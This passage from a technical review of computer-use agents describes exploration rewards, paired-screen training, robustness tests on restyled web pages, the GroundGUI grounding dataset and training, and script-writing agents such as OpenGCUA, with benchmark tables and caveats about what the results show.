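ScreenSearch doesn't apply this definition while it explores. It receives one point for reaching a new state, one for seeing a new transition, and a fraction of a point for moving to a state with a lower u. The researchers tested the last part of the reward from 150 starting screens, with 50 actions from each. It improved a cumulative measure of new states by 8.9%, but 66% of the states the system visited were highly ambiguous, compared with 49% when it was rewarded only for novelty. One reason may be that the system is rewarded each time it leaves an ambiguous screen and isn't penalized for returning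 to one.

The choice of candidate actions mattered more. The system found an average of 1.6 new states per start with hand-written preferences for certain actions, and 4.7 when it gave every available action the same initial weight.

### The same task on a different screen

The recordings from this exploration can also become training data. The switch test in *See, Think, Act* kept the screen fixed and changed the instruction, whereas Solodko and Wagle paired examples that had the same task but different screens and different correct actions. A model that always gave the task's usual action would therefore get one of the two wrong.

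They trained two versions of a model that predicts the next action, one with these pairs and one without. The data came from the Windows Settings program and included 22,028 three-step sequences. To measure how much each model used the screen, they shuffled the screens among the test examples and noted how far accuracy fell.

| Result | Without pairs | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next action | 53.1 | 52.6 |
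| Correct next action with shuffled screens | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Three correct actions in a row | 0.85 | 1.74 |
| Recovery after a screen change | 21.7 | 24.4 |

*Percentages. The shuffled row follows from the reported drops of 18.8 and 22.5 points.*

Without the pairs, the model kept almost two thirds of its accuracy when given a screen from a different example. It could often guess the action from the task alone, so ordinary training can produce good scores even if the model doesn't attend closely to the screen.

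Training on pairs made the model rely less on that habit but didn't make it choose the right action more often. The larger drop after shuffling comes mostly from lower accuracy on the wrong screens. When the researchers changed the screen but kept the task, the model changed its prediction in 66.5% of cases, and in the rest it repeated an action that no longer fitted.

The tests were also offline, so after each prediction the model received the next recorded screen, even if its own action would have led somewhere else. The results therefore don't show whether an agent trained this way would finish more tasks. And the two screens in a pair can differ in obvious ways, so a model can succeed without noticing a detail as small as a changed date.

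Yu and colleagues train models using the consequences of actions. They point out that learning to predict the next screen doesn't by itself teach a model which action to choose, so their method compares the results of candidate actions and focuses on the differences that matter for the user's goal.

### Training on restyled and resized pages

Another way to discourage habits is to vary the appearance of the training screens. Robotics researchers similarly randomise colours, textures and lighting in a simulator so that a robot doesn't learn to depend on them. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to saved web pages in GUI-Perturbed, as both a test and a source of training data.

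The researchers made three altered versions of each page. One changed the visual style and the order of buttons, one zoomed the page out to 70%, and one shrank the text. They also worded each instruction in two ways. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on the 'Submit' button", while a relational one gives its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

| Model | Direct | Relational | Relational at 70% zoom |
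|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

*Percentage of clicks that hit the target.*

The wording had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 27 to 56 points. Zooming out lowered it by 3 to 8 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. The new styles produced one significant drop in 12 comparisons, and the smaller text produced none. After zooming out, some models clicked where the target had been at normal zoom, which suggests that they had learned where targets usually appear.

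All three models started from the same base, so their differences come from later training. UI-TARS, which learned mainly from labelled GUI examples, was better than Qwen at direct instructions but worse at relational ones. GTA1 was trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks, and it did best at both. This suggests that reinforcement learning may help, although GTA1 also received different data.

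Wang and colleagues then trained UI-TARS on the altered pages using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, in this case equal to 0.042% of the model. The training didn't help. On the unaltered pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction, the model hit 63.3% of targets before training, 63.1% after training on 6,500 examples, 62.9% after one pass through about 25,000, and 61.4% after three passes.

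The paper concludes that more data made the model worse, but only the last drop looks clear, since two tests of the untrained model differed by 0.3 points. The extra training passes may have done more harm than the extra examples. It is clearer that the training didn't help, because zooming out still lowered the model's score by 5.4 to 6.0 points after every version of the training, about as much as before. Training on 25,000 ordinary GUI examples brought no improvement either, so the strange-looking pages were not the only problem. The experiment tested only one small model and one light training method, so heavier training might still work.

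### GroundGUI's larger training set

*GROUNDGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had much more success with about 25 times as many examples. Its dataset, ScreenRef, has 586,000 screenshots and 633,000 instructions, each with the position of its target or a label marking the target as missing.

Nearly half of the instructions are for screens from websites, desktop programs and Android apps, where the positions come from the software's own list of elements. The rest come from tutorial videos. Software finds moments when a small part of the picture changes, GPT-5.5 describes the action, and other models locate the target in the frame before the action. About half of all instructions identify the target by its text, a quarter by its position and a fifth by its appearance.

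In the remaining 3.5%, the target is missing and the model should decline to click. The researchers made these examples by pairing instructions with randomly chosen frames and checking the pairs with another model. Most random pairs are easy to reject because the screen will rarely contain anything that closely resembles the requested element.

Qwen3-VL-8B first learned to imitate the labelled answers in ScreenRef. It then had two more stages of training on 12,000 examples from another dataset, GroundCUA.

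The first stage is self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives the screenshot with the target outlined, along with the target's name and position. The model being trained receives the plain screenshot and writes the coordinates. For each digit it writes, training shifts its probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. An error in the hundreds digit, which separated the Miramar's two "Cancel" buttons in the earlier example, counts three times as much as an error in the units digit.

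The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model tries each example eight times and scores 1 for a click inside the target and 0 for a miss. Training compares each score with the average of the other seven. If two attempts hit, each hit gets 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 and each miss gets 0 − 2/7 = −2/7, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the hits. If all eight miss, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Self-distillation gives feedback even on failed attempts, so the model is more likely to hit the target when reinforcement learning begins.

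| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | After imitation on ScreenRef | After both further stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 49.9 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| UI-Vision | 17.5 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| OSWorld-G | 54.8 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 86.8 |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 95.2 |

*Percentage of instructions the model handled correctly.*

The total gain was 14.0 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 20.8 on UI-Vision, a test on desktop software. Imitation on ScreenRef accounts for 12.5 and 16.8 of those points, respectively. The dataset's content seems to matter as well as its size. Before training, the same model averaged 69.4% on the four tests other than UI-Vision. Xie and colleagues found that training on two other public datasets raised this average to 72.9% and 73.7%, while training on ScreenRef raised it to 76.4%.

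The UI-Vision gain calls for some caution because GroundCUA shares many images with that test. The researchers removed only identical screenshots, so training may have included very similar ones. The two further stages also helped most on UI-Vision. The original model had scored just 1.2% on the test's position-based instructions, below several older models, so part of the gain may come from learning to handle such instructions at all.

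These results don't contradict GUI-Perturbed. UI-TARS had already learned from millions of GUI examples before its light retraining, while Qwen3-VL-8B was a general-purpose model with more left to learn.

GroundGUI still has trouble with the cases that cause the most confusion. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it found 67.5% to 89.8% of text targets, depending on the type of software, but only 35.0% to 50.9% of icons. It followed 26.3% of UI-Vision's position-based instructions. On OSWorld-G, it correctly declined only 22.2% of requests for a missing element, so it would usually click something the user hadn't asked for.

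### Writing programs in place of clicking

An agent can also avoid some confusion by looking at the screen less. OpenAI now recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write short scripts to operate the computer, and keeps its older tool for single clicks and keystrokes as an alternative.

*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) released an open system of this kind, developed at Alibaba. At each step, the model writes a Python program that can click, type, run shell commands, repeat an operation and check a result before continuing. The program returns its text output, and the model receives a new screenshot only if it requests one. The model can also keep a list of unfinished work that distinguishes changes it has made from changes it has checked.

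The researchers tested eight models on the 82 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 that don't need the internet. Agents that were not limited to the mouse and keyboard had an average partial score of 64.9, compared with 45.3 for agents that were, and took 53% fewer steps. They also fully completed 31% of the tasks, up from about 20%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest completion rate, which rose from 36.6% to 46.3%.

The paper also gives scores for four models used in an agent that could run shell commands but had to choose its list of actions in advance.

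| Model | Mouse and keyboard | With shell commands | Full OpenGCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

*Partial scores out of 100.*

On average, shell commands, which bypass the graphical interface, account for 16.1 of the 22.9 points these models gained. The rest came from writing programs and from the models' control over screenshots and their task lists. The scores don't show how many confusions the shell commands prevented, since a command that edits a whole file also saves time and clicks.

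In one recorded run, GPT-6 Astra's program copied a draft email from the window, compared it with a saved version, and would click "Send" only if the texts matched. In another task, a program clicked through seven sections of a website and confirmed from the page's code that each click had opened the right one. A similar check at the Miramar would stop the agent if it had opened the 12 May booking, no matter how alike the two pages looked. Commands can also read exact text from a file, which removes the risk of misreading small print. They can also check facts that the screen doesn't show, such as whether a file exists.

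A tool's text output is sometimes the only evidence of what an action did. *ToolCUA* (2026) describes an agent that combines clicks with other tools. The agent is told that some tool actions won't visibly change the screen, and that it should rely on the tool's reply when appropriate.

OpenGCUA's programs could not read accessibility trees in the OSWorld tests, so the model often had to look at another screenshot to check whether a button was enabled. The researchers added accessibility trees to a separate version for people's own computers, where a program can read a button's state and press it without using coordinates. They have tried that version on only four tasks, so the 19.6-point gain is not evidence of the trees' value.

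Several confusions remain even when an agent writes programs:

- **Look-alike elements.** A program that clicks on a position can still hit the wrong button, and then carries out its remaining actions on the wrong screen. The instructions to the model recommend checking the screen after about five to ten mouse or keyboard actions.
- **Hidden state.** Shell commands don't see unsaved changes in an open program. An agent that reads the file may get an old version of the document on the screen.
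- **Stale screens.** Finding an element and clicking it in the same program shortens the delay between looking and acting but doesn't remove it.
- **The wrong window.** While working on an Amazon page, Qwen3.8-Max took a screenshot of the whole desktop and got a Taobao login page that was in front. GPT-6 Astra took its screenshot directly from the Amazon page.

Programs can also repeat a mistake many times. In one task, an agent had to fill in 125 answers in a workbook. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a program that covered fixed ranges of rows and processed only 85 questions. The program reported that number, but the model left the other 40 cells empty. GPT-6 Astra's program used the workbook's contents to find the questions and filled in all 125 answers.

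The agent has no shell access to the Miramar hotel's server, but it could write a browser program that finds the card containing "21 May" on the hotel's website and presses the "Cancel" button inside it. The program would choose the right card wherever it appeared in the list, as long as the site didn't change between the search and the click. The dialog that follows would still show no date, but the agent would have better grounds for pressing "Yes" because the program had selected the booking by its text rather than its position on the screen.
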